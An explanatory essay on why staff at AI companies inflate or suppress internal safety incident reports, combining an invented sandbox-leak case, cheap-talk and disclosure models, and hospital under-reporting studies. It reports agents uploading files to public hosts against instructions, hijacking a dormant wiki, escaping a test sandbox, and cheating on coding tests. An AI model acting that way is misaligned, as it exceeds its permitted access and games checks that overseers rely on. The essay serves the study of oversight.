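# Incentives to exaggerate or conceal incidents in AI companies' internal safety reporting

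## How an incident report travels inside an AI company

Internal safety reporting is how people in an organisation tell those above them that something has gone wrong, or nearly has. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear power stations depend on it. So do the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because much can go wrong before customers use a model. The developer trains and tests the model, and often uses it in-house as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, writing code, running commands and moving files on the company's machines.

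The executives who decide whether to launch a model usually do not read its logs. They learn of incidents through a reporting chain, the sequence of people a report passes through, from whoever notices the problem to the executives and board. Most people on that chain have a budget, a deadline or a reputation that depends on what the report contains. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that when each level of management has an incentive to pass on good news, senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information it needs to judge a risk. They describe only the pressure to play down problems, but a team that is short of staff, computing power or time also has a reason to exaggerate them.

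### Incidents, near misses and severity ratings

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the people and controls around it, caused harm, or broke a safety or security rule even if no one was harmed. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which agents working together uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

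A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose an agent proposes a command that would wipe a shared database, and the engineer whose approval it needs reads the command and refuses. The controls worked, but a more tired engineer might have approved it.

An incident's severity rating, assigned by a person or by software, usually determines who hears about the incident and what resources follow. OpenAI monitored its own coding agents over five months and tens of millions of recorded sessions, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers, and no real conversation reached the highest level.

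Other writers define these categories differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as a kind of incident, and they found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that when criteria are vague, companies interpret them differently and nobody can compare the results. Two teams inside one company can also interpret them differently. How a company categorises an event can also determine whether outsiders learn of it. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and that company officials had known. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*,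 OpenAI responded that the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

### One report on its way up

In this invented case, a company plans to launch a model in nine days. During a cybersecurity test, the model's agent should stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. In three of forty runs, the agent reaches the internet through a server that supplies software packages, and in one of those three it uploads a file to a public hosting site.

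An engineer spots the odd traffic on a Tuesday afternoon. She knows more about the event than anyone after her will, and she knows that she doesn't know what was in the file. She can also decide that there will be no report, which nobody further up can do. If she wants to file one, she probably has several ways to do it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a typical developer's controls from public documents and found that Anthropic, for one, takes such reports through the workplace chat program Slack. She set up the package server, so she would be reporting her own mistake. The launch might slip, her colleagues would lose their weekend, and she owns shares in the company. But reporting might also earn her some credit for the catch, and she would be safe if the upload came to light later. She writes: "Agent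 reached the open internet via the package server in 3 of 40 runs. In one run it uploaded a file to a public host. Contents unknown."

Her team lead has read her note but not the logs. Unlike her, he knows that he has promised the test results by Friday and that next year's headcount will be discussed next month. He can forward her note as it stands, rewrite it, hold it back, or ask her to find out more. The sandbox leak reflects badly on his team, and he would have to explain a delay to the launch. He passes on a shorter version: "Unintended network access in some evaluation runs, caused by a misconfigured server. Now fixed." This summary is true but leaves out the upload.

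The shorter version goes to triage, the first sorting of reports by urgency and credibility. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a process OpenAI announced in September 2026 for cases in which a model departs from its intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Reviewers assess what occurred, what remains unknown and whether the event affected anyone outside the company, then put the case on one of three tracks, depending on how much investigation it needs. The triage officer in the invented company sees dozens of reports a week, so she can compare cases, which the engineer can't, but she has only the text unless she asks for more. She can raise or lower the grade, merge the report with others, or return it with questions. If she gives too many high grades, the executives will stop reading them, and if she misses a serious case,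 she will be blamed. Her company grades incidents from 1, the gravest, to 4, and grades 1 and 2 go to the executives the same day. She reads "now fixed" in this report and gives it a 3, which puts it in a weekly digest.

The executives get one line in the digest: "Sandbox misconfiguration in evaluations, resolved." They know more about the business than anyone below them but almost nothing about this event. They have little need to change the wording, because they decide whether the launch goes ahead, whether someone investigates further, and what the board will read. The strongest pressures on them are the launch date, revenue, the value of their own shares, and the legal exposure that comes with having known. OpenAI executives reportedly told two employees who worried about the monitoring of models under test that testing had to move as fast as possible to release on time, according to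 *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story republished by DT Next.

A written record makes it harder to give a different account of a decision later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to document relevant reports to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. This internal group assesses whether a proposed deployment is safe. It is less clear from outside who may then act on a bad report. Carlucci and colleagues found that the developers' public documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model's use but don't name who holds it. They add that such a person may well exist without the public knowing.

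A board committee meets a few times a year and mostly sees what management puts before it. In the invented company, its quarterly paper contains the entry "Grade 3 incidents: four, all closed." The directors know less than anyone else on the chain, although they have the most power to act, since they can summon the engineer or dismiss the chief executive. A scandal could damage their reputations, but they also have some reason not to look for problems they would then have to act on. It is hard to establish how often real boards hear about individual incidents. OpenAI commits in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to putting material changes to the framework before the board's Safety and Security Committee, but its published outline of incident handling goes from triage to investigation to external reporting without mentioning the board. According to AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing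 at AI companies, employees' safety concerns may reach the committee by a separate route.

Finally, the company has to decide whether to notify an outside body. California gives developers 15 days to report certain incidents and 24 hours when a threat is imminent. The company's lawyers judge whether the event fits the legal definition based on the written record they have. In this case they read about a misconfigured server, now fixed, and see nothing to report. If the record had still mentioned the upload, they would at least have had to ask what the uploaded file contained.

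### Ways to shrink an event and ways to enlarge it

Whether the team lead did anything wrong depends on why he left out the upload. Suppression means knowingly withholding, delaying or playing down an incident. Inflation means knowingly overstating the number, severity or certainty of incidents. The word "knowingly" is essential to both definitions, because nearly every form of distortion can also happen honestly and leave the same written record.

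| What someone does | How it would look in the invented case | Honest conduct with the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Suppression** | | |
| Not filing | The engineer repairs the server and writes nothing | She takes the traffic for a routine software update |
| Delaying | The lead holds the report until the day after launch | He is waiting for the log that would identify the file |
| Downgrading | Triage gives a 3 where the written criteria call for a 2 | The criteria allow either reading |
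| Vague wording | "Unintended network access in some runs" | The writer does not yet know the details |
| Telling someone only orally | The lead mentions it to a director in the corridor | It is urgent and talking is quickest |
| **Inflation** | | |
| Upgrading | A safety team asks for a 1 because only 1s bring new staff | The team assumes the worst about a file nobody has opened |
| Splitting | Someone files three reports, one for each run | The form asks for one entry per run |
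| Presenting a test result as a real-world event | "Our model broke out and leaked data", with no mention of a test | The writer thinks everyone knows it was a test |
| Overstating certainty | "The file held customer data" | The writer believes it, and turns out to be wrong |

Bundling several events into one report can make a problem look smaller, or at least more recent, just as splitting one event into several can make it look bigger. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged often waiting until it could collate several instances before publishing. That delay is not by itself evidence of an intent to hide anything. Many of OpenAI's 1,000 or so moderate alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke a system to see how it fails, and OpenAI disclosed this. Someone who knew where the alerts came from but quoted the 1,000 as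 a count of spontaneous misbehaviour would be exaggerating. An early report that proves wrong is different from deliberate exaggeration, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished investigation will produce premature and unreliable reports.

Many incidents go unreported without anyone deciding to hide them. Sometimes nobody notices them. Carlucci and colleagues cite an Anthropic document in which human reviewers read about thirty summaries of agent activity a week, which leaves a lot of activity that no person reads. Sometimes a person sees the event but does not recognise it as reportable, which is easy while the definitions remain unsettled. Sometimes the person does not know whom to tell. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues examined, incident reporting was one of four duties that no named person or body carried out, though someone may be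 responsible for it without having been publicly named.

Under-reporting is any shortfall of reports against real incidents, deliberate or not, and it is much easier to demonstrate than suppression. OpenAI says that its automated monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. If those others were real incidents, employees under-reported, but the comparison doesn't show whether they saw the events and kept quiet or never saw them. To show suppression, an investigator needs evidence of what someone knew at the time, such as an earlier draft with the upload still in it. The remedies also differ. Better monitoring and a clearer definition would help an engineer who mistook the traffic for an update, but a clearer definition will do little for one who understood it and was afraid for her job.

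### Why the same person can face both pressures

As a first approximation, product teams conceal incidents and safety teams exaggerate them. A product team is responsible for meeting the launch date, and an incident brings blame and delay. A safety team has to justify its budget, and a quarter with few incidents is poor evidence that its work is needed. Safety teams can also be disbanded. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks.

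The approximation breaks down quickly, though. If the safety team approved the sandbox a month ago, the leak is its own failure, and it has a strong reason to call the leak minor. A product engineer who thinks the model needs another month of work may welcome a grade 1. The team lead in the invented case plays down the event nine days before launch. A month later, when he asks for two more engineers to maintain sandboxes at the headcount meeting, the same three runs out of forty are his best argument. His job and the facts haven't changed, but the listener can now give him engineers, whereas before launch she could only take something away from him.

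Campos and colleagues recommend separating the executive who runs the risk process from the managers who make the risk decisions, so that launch pressure does not fall on both. That should weaken the motive to conceal incidents. It does less to prevent exaggeration, because a chief risk officer also has a department, and it is easier to argue for enlarging it when risk appears high. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Inside a company, one document often has to serve both goals and support a budget request as well. If an engineer's note were used only to repair a package server, the engineer would have little reason to exaggerate or downplay the problem.

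## What a reporter gains and loses, and what the reader of a report can infer

### When a report is worth filing

An engineer who notices an incident gains from reporting it only if somebody then acts on it, but she bears the cost of reporting either way. Leaving conscience aside for the moment, she reports if:

(chance that someone acts) × (value of the fix to her) > (expected cost of reporting)

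A reporter's losses include blame, the effort of writing the report and answering questions about it, and delay to work she cares about. Hardly anyone weighs these losses against the benefits numerically, and the units are arbitrary, but an example shows which changes would alter her choice. Suppose she values the fix at 10 and puts her losses from reporting at 3. If she sees a 20% chance that anyone will act, the report is worth 2 to her, so she stays silent. At 40% it is worth 4, so she files it. The threshold is 30%, where the report's value equals her losses.

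Her fear of blame was the same in both cases. She stayed silent at 20% because she expected the report to achieve too little. Greater fear can also keep her silent. If the chance of action stays at 40% but she has just watched a manager humiliate a colleague for reporting, her expected loss from reporting might rise from 3 to 5, which is more than her expected gain of 4. An executive who receives no reports cannot tell which reason kept people silent, and the remedies differ. A company that promises not to punish reporters may cut the expected loss from 3 to 1 and still hear nothing from people who see a 5% chance of action, because their expected gain is only 0.5. Investigating teams at random, so that an investigation does not reveal who reported, has the same limitation.

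The 10 is what the fix is worth to the engineer. The company could lose thousands of times as much without the fix, but she doesn't receive the savings, so staying silent can be sensible for her even when it does her employer great harm. For the team lead in the invented case, the value may even be negative, since a proper fix could make him miss the launch date. He then becomes less willing to report as the chance that a report leads to action rises.

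A reporter may also face a penalty for staying silent if the event comes to light later. A 10% chance of a penalty of 20 adds 2 to the left-hand side, and the new total of 4 is enough to justify the report that was not worth filing at a 20% chance of action. She can also raise the chance of action by exaggerating. If an accurate report has a 20% chance of getting a response and one that calls the event critical has a 40% chance, then without the penalty for silence only the exaggerated report is worth filing, though the later consequences of a false alarm could change that. A company that ignores accurate reports should therefore expect some staff to stay silent and others to exaggerate.

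### Why exact severity ratings do not survive

How much an exaggerated report achieves depends on whether the reader believes it, and a sensible reader knows why people exaggerate. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it takes no effort or money to send and the recipient cannot check it. "I'd call this an eight out of ten" is an example. The standard model, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), shows that a well-informed but biased sender ends up reporting, in effect, only the range in which the truth lies. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repairs incorrect statements in the proof but finds that the theorem itself is correct.

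In the usual worked example, the severity of an event is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the reporter sees this number. The leader then chooses a response on the same scale, where a response near 0 might be an hour of an engineer's time and a response near 1 a cancelled launch. The leader's ideal response equals the severity, and the reporter's is larger by a fixed amount b, the bias, which both of them know. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual response and their own ideal, so one large miss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

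Suppose that b is 0.1 and the leader takes every number at face value. A reporter who has seen an event of severity 0.4 wants a response of 0.5, so she reports 0.5. If the leader learns to subtract 0.1, the reporter switches to 0.6. No discount solves the problem, because a reporter who has seen a 0.4 would rather use whatever words would convince the leader that it was a 0.5. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) restates the result that a single exchange can convey full information only if b is exactly zero.

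Coarse grades can remain informative because they don't let a reporter ask for a slightly larger response. With only two grades, a reporter who exaggerates gets a much larger response, which may be more than even she wants. Suppose b is 0.1, so she wants a response 0.1 above the event's true severity. The line between the grades then falls at 0.3. A leader who hears "low" knows only that the severity is between 0 and 0.3, and responds with the average, 0.15. A leader who hears "high" responds with 0.65, the average of 0.3 and 1. A reporter whose event is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she is indifferent. If her event is 0.2, she wants 0.3. The response to "low" is 0.15 away from that and the response to "high" is 0.35 away, so she truthfully reports "low". If her event is above 0.3, she prefers "high".

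If a company's handbook put the line at 0.5 instead, the line would not stay there. The leader would at first respond to "low" with 0.25 and "high" with 0.75. Someone with an event of 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so she files it as high, as does everyone whose event is above 0.4. Once the leader realises that "high" now starts at 0.4, the responses drop to 0.2 and 0.7, and the line moves to 0.35, then to 0.325, and so on towards 0.3. The names of the grades make no difference, and Dean (2017) remarks in *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes that derive the model step by step, that the names of football teams would work just as well.

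For any number of grades N, *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the upper boundary of grade i as i/N + 2bi(i − N). With b = 0.1 and two grades, the first boundary is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, as before. Each grade is wider than the one below it by 4b, according to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models that give advice. The widths must add up to 1, so only a few grades fit. The thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) imply that two grades need a bias below 1/4, three below 1/12, and four below 1/24.

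The last column of the table shows how much of the leader's expected squared error the grades remove, compared with hearing nothing at all.

| Bias b | Most grades possible | Where the lines fall | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.03 | 4 | 0.07, 0.26, 0.57 | 88% |
| 0 | no limit | exact reports | 100% |

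If staff at the invented company want responses 0.1 larger than its executives do, its four grades can carry no more information than two, however carefully the company defines them. Nobody can measure a real team's bias on this scale, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. Even a moderate disagreement about how strongly to respond removes most of the distinctions a severity scale can convey, and the top grade becomes the least informative because it covers the widest range of events.

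At b = 0.25, the cutoff between "low" and "high" reaches zero. The leader would respond with 0.5 to "high" and with almost nothing to "low". A reporter with the most trivial possible event wants a response of 0.25, halfway between the two, so either grade suits them equally. Anyone with a worse event reports "high". Since everyone uses the same grade, it carries no information, and the leader responds with 0.5 to every event, whatever its severity.

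The reporter also loses from this. With two grades and b = 0.1, her expected loss is about 0.041. Exact reporting would reduce it to 0.01, because every response would then miss her ideal by exactly 0.1, and would reduce the leader's expected loss from about 0.031 to zero. *On the Price of Transparency* also considers a sender who publicly commits to a way of reporting before she sees the event, and in this example she chooses to tell the truth. A promise would not be enough, because she would be tempted to misreport again at the next incident, so she would need a rule that removes her discretion over the grade.

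The results reverse when the reporter wants a smaller response than the leader does, a case covered in Dean's notes. If the difference is 0.1 and there are two grades, the line between them falls at 0.7, and the leader responds with 0.35 to "low" and 0.85 to "high". A reporter who sees an event of 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, which is again 0.25 from either. "Low" is now the vague grade, because it covers everything from a harmless glitch to an event of 0.69, which gets about half the response it needs.

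An executive can infer from the two cases that a severity grade is more informative when it goes against the reporting team's interests, such as "minor" from a team that would like the incident to look big or "severe" from a team with a launch next week. The grade a team would like to give anyway deserves the least weight. In the invented company, the team lead wanted a small response, so triage should have treated his account as compatible with a wide range of events, some of them serious.

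These are the best outcomes the model allows. Dean points out that there is always another, which economists call babbling, where the sender picks words at random and the receiver ignores them. Neither can do better by changing alone, since careful writing doesn't help if the receiver ignores it, and there is nothing to learn from reading random words. This can happen even if the two want exactly the same thing, so a company whose executives have stopped reading the weekly digest may be in this position without any conflict of interest.

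A wider audience can also make communication worse. In an example from *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, witnesses increase the sender's effective bias, which can leave the sender and receiver with one fewer grade. A company channel that hundreds of people read could have a similar effect if reporters write partly for the onlookers.

### Evidence the reader can check

All of this assumes that the leader has only the reporter's word. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this tradition in the economics of communication with a second, which assumes that people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, either because the buyer could expose him with a demonstration or because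 the law forbids it. Milgrom showed that the buyer should assume the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, and that the salesman then does best to reveal everything relevant. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, also published in 1981.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose a team lead holds a log that proves how severe an event was. He can show or withhold the log, but he cannot forge it. Unlike the reporter in the cheap-talk model, he always wants the smallest response he can get. If nobody showed a log, the leader would assume an average severity of 0.5, so anyone with a milder event would gain by showing the log. Once they all do, the leader infers that an event without a log lies between 0.5 and 1, and assumes 0.75. Now everyone below 0.75 shows the log, the leader's assumption rises to 0.875, and the process continues until only a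 person with the worst possible event has nothing to gain from showing the log. If the team lead instead wants the largest possible response, the process runs the other way. The leader takes a missing log to mean a trivial event, so anyone with a more severe one shows the log.

Milgrom's salesman may also be as vague as he likes, as long as what he says is true. The team lead's summary, "Unintended network access in some evaluation runs", is vague but true. A reader who reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would assume the worst that the words allow, for example that "some" meant most of the forty runs and that "access" included sending files out. The triage officer did the opposite and settled on a 3.

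She was not necessarily foolish, because people who are hiding nothing are also vague when they don't know the details. Milgrom's proof requires that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme assumption. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. He argued that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can hide among managers who have no news.

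Suppose there is a 75% chance that the lead knows an incident's severity, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and that he cannot prove his ignorance when he doesn't know. In equilibrium, he discloses any event milder than two-thirds and withholds the rest. Half of all silences then come from leads who know nothing, whose events have an average severity of 0.5. The other half come from leads who are hiding an event in the worst third of the scale, where the average is about 0.83. The leader cannot tell the two groups apart, so he assumes a severity of two-thirds, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. If the chance that the lead knows rises to 96%, he withholds only the worst sixth, but those are the events the leader most needs to hear about.

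This matters for AI companies because much of what an AI system does is logged. The log of an agent's run can include each command it gave, each file it moved and each server it contacted. Anyone with access to the logs can check the claims "3 of 40 runs" and "uploaded a file to a public host" in the engineer's note, but they can't use the logs to verify her opinion that the sandbox design is unsafe or that the next model will find another way out. Incident reports usually contain both kinds of claim. A leader can ask for proof of what happened but has to treat the forecast as cheap talk and allow for the reporter's bias. A reader can check a severity rating if it follows from a recorded fact, for example under a rule that every transfer to an outside host counts as at least a 2, but not if it rests on somebody's sense of how bad things might have been.

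Logs also help with Dye's objection if they record who opened them. A lead who read the network log on Wednesday cannot plausibly say in November that he never knew. In a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. But if opening a log creates proof of knowledge, a manager who would rather not know can leave it closed, as the team lead in the invented case did. Access records therefore work better when someone has a duty to read the logs.

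An executive also cannot read forty full transcripts. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of the available pieces of information, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the k most favourable. If the executive has time for five transcripts and the product team chooses them, she will probably see the five mildest, all of them genuine. She should infer that the other thirty-five are at least as serious as the worst of the five. She would learn more by choosing five at random herself.

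A report is also hard to interpret when the reporter knows only part of the truth. *Modeling skepticism* (2025), a lecture on a 1994 model by Shin, examines a manager with partial knowledge of his firm's value. He discloses all the good news he has and suppresses the bad, so investors have reason to be sceptical of what he tells them as well as of his silences. Investigators who have read only half of the logs are in much the same position. Their statement that "We have found no evidence that the file contained customer data" may be accurate, but the leader can infer little from it without knowing how many of the relevant logs they have read.

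### Conscience, reputation and a second reporter

Both families of models assume a single reporter who has no professional ethics, whose bias the reader knows, and who deals with the reader only once. Inside a company, all four assumptions fail to some degree.

The assumption that most overstates what an executive can infer from a report is that she knows the reporter's bias. The team lead wants a small response before the launch and a large one when he asks for headcount. If the executive doesn't know which motive is stronger, she can't tell whether his "high" starts at 0.3 or at 0.7, so she can't correct for his bias. She can make a better guess by looking at what he stands to gain that month, but she will sometimes be wrong.

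Conscience can make people report more truthfully than their incentives alone would. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) tested the Crawford–Sobel model in laboratory experiments and found that, as the model predicts, less information gets through when the interests of sender and receiver diverge. Average payoffs were also very close to the predicted ones. But senders consistently revealed more of the truth than they would have if they had cared only about their own payoff. Engineers with a professional commitment to safety may well do the same, though it would be rash to assume they do so to the same degree, because laboratory senders have no stake in a product launch and no manager to answer to.

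In the model of *Truth and Deception* (2026), communication can become fully informative if the sender dislikes lying even slightly. The intuition is that if people dislike lying more with each extra step of exaggeration, they exaggerate by a predictable amount, which the reader can subtract. This requires the reader to know roughly how much everyone exaggerates. In a company where others routinely overstate severity by one grade, triage staff will downgrade a newcomer's honest 2 to a 3.

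Repeated dealings give both people something to lose. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* studies this setting and finds that an adviser and a decision-maker can sustain truthful reports if the decision-maker accepts a compromise between their ideal responses, though one closer to the decision-maker's own. In the example with b = 0.1, the leader might agree to respond at 0.03 above the true severity, provided that the reports are exact. The leader's loss falls from about 0.031 to 0.0009, and the reporter's from about 0.041 to 0.0049. In a company, executives would habitually do slightly more about each incident than they think necessary, and their staff would stop inflating reports.

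The bargain between reporter and leader is easier to keep if the leader eventually learns how bad each event was and both stay in their jobs long enough to care. At a company that reorganises its teams every few months, they may not stay that long, and the leader may never learn how bad a near miss could have been. A reporter may also hold back a true report that she cannot yet prove because she fears colleagues will think her an alarmist.

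A leader can also assign two investigators to argue opposite sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines why an organisation might prefer two partisans to one neutral investigator when rewards depend on the decision that follows. Suppose a single investigator gets credit when her work changes the company's plans. Once she has found evidence that a leak was serious, she has little reason to look for evidence that it was harmless, which could only cancel the first finding and leave the plans as they were. If one person has to find evidence for a delay and another has to find evidence against it, neither undoes their own work by searching hard. The company has to reward both. It can save money by letting the second start only after the first has reported, but then either the decision comes later or somebody searches less.

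Concealment is also harder when reporters have opposing interests and the evidence can be checked. The product team would like to leave out the upload, but a safety team that wants a delay would put it in the first line. Almost every fact helps one of the two teams, so the leader no longer has to infer anything from what a report leaves out.

Two teams with opposing biases can help the leader even when neither can prove anything. Suppose that a safety team wants a response 0.1 larger than the leader's ideal and a product team wants one 0.1 smaller. Both know the severity, and each says only "low" or "high" without hearing the other. In one equilibrium, the safety team says "high" for anything above 0.2 and the product team only for events above 0.8. The leader responds with 0.1 when both say "low" and 0.9 when both say "high". When they disagree, the leader can infer that the severity is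 between 0.2 and 0.8, and responds with 0.5. This removes about 77% of the leader's expected squared error, compared with 63% when only one team reports.

The two teams must want different things, and both must know about the incident. If the safety team approved the sandbox, the two teams do not want different things. If everyone in both teams holds shares whose value depends on the launch, their interests also differ less than you would expect from the organisation chart. In the invented case, no second team saw the logs.

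## Why staff keep quiet about incidents

An executive can allow for the bias in a report only if somebody has filed one. The engineer in the invented case might never write her note. She could mistake the odd traffic for a routine software update, or recognise it and fear trouble because she set up the package server herself. She might remember that nobody answered her last three reports, or not want to give her team lead bad news. Researchers have studied all four causes, mostly outside the technology industry, and several can apply to one person at once. An executive should ask how often staff fail to recognise incidents before asking how much they are hiding.

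### Events that nobody sees as reportable

Researchers need a source other than staff reports to count the incidents that staff don't report. In hospitals, they can use patients' medical records. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) describes such a study by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General. Inspectors randomly sampled 780 of the nearly one million patients discharged from hospitals in October 2008 who had Medicare, the public insurance that mainly serves older Americans. Doctors read the records that a first screening had flagged for signs of harm, and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded each event, and received answers about 293.

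All 189 hospitals that responded had a system meant to catch any harm to a patient. The systems had recorded 40 of the 293 incidents, a capture rate (the share of real incidents that a reporting system records) of about 14%. Staff did no better with the most serious cases, reporting two of the 18 that left a patient dead or permanently disabled.

The inspectors also asked the hospitals to explain each missing report.

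| What happened to the event | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| **Staff reported it** | **14%** |
| **Staff probably did not see it as reportable** | **62%** |
| No visible error had caused it | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put the harm right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's mandatory reporting list | 9% |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
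| Symptoms appeared only after the patient had left | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| The hospital gave no reason | 2% |
| **Staff usually report such events but did not report this one** | **25%** |

Nearly three-quarters of the missing reports were apparently missing because staff did not think there was anything to report. Many seem to have believed that incident reports were for mistakes, but treatment can harm a patient without anyone making a mistake. Staff were also more likely to report familiar kinds of event. They reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections, which are a common cause of harm. A fall happens at one moment, and hospitals train people to report it. Some administrators worried that this pattern draws money towards falls and away from slower, less visible harms such as blood clots.

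The same thing could easily happen at an AI company. An agent deleting a database is like a patient's fall, because everyone can see that it happened and when. An agent cheating on a coding test in one run out of twenty is more like a catheter infection. Engineers who see it every week may come to regard it as an ordinary nuisance, particularly if the agent's instructions didn't forbid it and nobody made an error.

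The hospital explanations, however, came from administrators about two years after the events, not from the nurses and doctors who had stayed silent. An administrator would probably rather say that staff misunderstood the rules than that they were afraid of their managers, and the list of reasons has no entry for fear. Fear may explain some of the 62%, and also some of the 25%, where administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would report. The capture rate is also uncertain, since some hospitals may have failed to find or hand over existing reports. It would be a mistake to apply the 14% to another industry. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, concludes that injuries are commonly under-reported but that the measured level of under-reporting depends on the method.

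Workers give similar reasons when asked directly. Moore, Cigularov and colleagues (2013), in *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries*, sent a questionnaire to 614 members of a union in the north-western United States. Of the 135 who replied, 36 admitted that they had at some point failed to report an injury at work. They could choose any number of 21 possible reasons. The most common, at 72%, was that the injury was small. Almost half accepted pain as a natural part of the job, and 36% were not sure that their work had caused the symptoms. The sample is tiny, and only 22% of recipients replied. The answers may also understate fear, because someone worried about losing their job might find it easier to say that the injury was small.

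### Fear of blame

Fear still came up often in the same survey. A quarter of the 36 thought no contractor would hire them again if they filed a claim, 22% expected to lose their current job, and 8% expected management to retaliate. Moore and colleagues also describe a study of hotel room cleaners by Scherzer, Rugulies and Krause, in which 26% of those who had not reported an injury gave fear as a reason. US Army soldiers did not report about half of their injuries to medical staff, and worry about future career opportunities was among the most common reasons, according to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company that also reviews earlier research.

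Surveys like these can detect only the fear that people will admit to. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, found it while trying to show that well-led hospital units make fewer drug errors. For Edmondson (1996), *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential reports from staff. Their counts ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days across the units. Edmondson compared these counts with a survey in which staff rated their unit and its nurse manager. Contrary to her expectation, units that rated their manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, on a scale where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely. The correlations for staff ratings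 of the unit's performance and of working relationships were nearly the same.

Good coaching is unlikely to make nurses careless. Edmondson argued that the counts depended on both how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them, and that good managers had increased that willingness. The best evidence is in a note, where she separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. The number of errors known only because somebody had volunteered the information had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that chart review had also found, the correlation was 0.31, which with eight units could easily be chance. Good leadership seems to have affected how many errors people reported more than how many they made. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, watched the units at work and ranked them by how openly staff discussed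 mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error counts, apart from one unit.

A team with more incidents can therefore report fewer of them. Suppose one team has 20 incidents a month and reports 80% of them, while another has 40 and reports 20%. The first team files 16 reports and the second files 8. An executive who ranks teams by their report counts will praise the second team, which has twice as many incidents, unless she has an independent estimate of how many go unreported. If she then presses the first team to lower its count, its members can do so most quickly by not reporting incidents.

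Edmondson could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so she could only speculate that open units also make fewer mistakes. Her study covered just eight units, and only 55% of the questionnaires came back. Her direct measure of willingness to report had a 0.55 correlation with the error counts, which was not statistically significant in so small a sample. The same uncertainty affects other research. Vogus and Sutcliffe examined how trust in managers and other features of 78 nursing units related to reported medication errors. If a study like this found fewer reports in units with more trust, those units might be safer or their staff might be reporting less, and the count alone would not show which.

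Edmondson found these differences between units, even within one hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she attributes them to small work groups of about four to twenty people and to the doctors and managers in charge of them. A nurse in one of the punitive units said that after an error she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". The manager of the most open unit thought it essential that nobody be punished for a mistake. If AI companies resemble hospitals in this way, a company-wide survey could show a reassuring average while two or three teams report almost nothing, and executives would have no obvious way to tell which ones.

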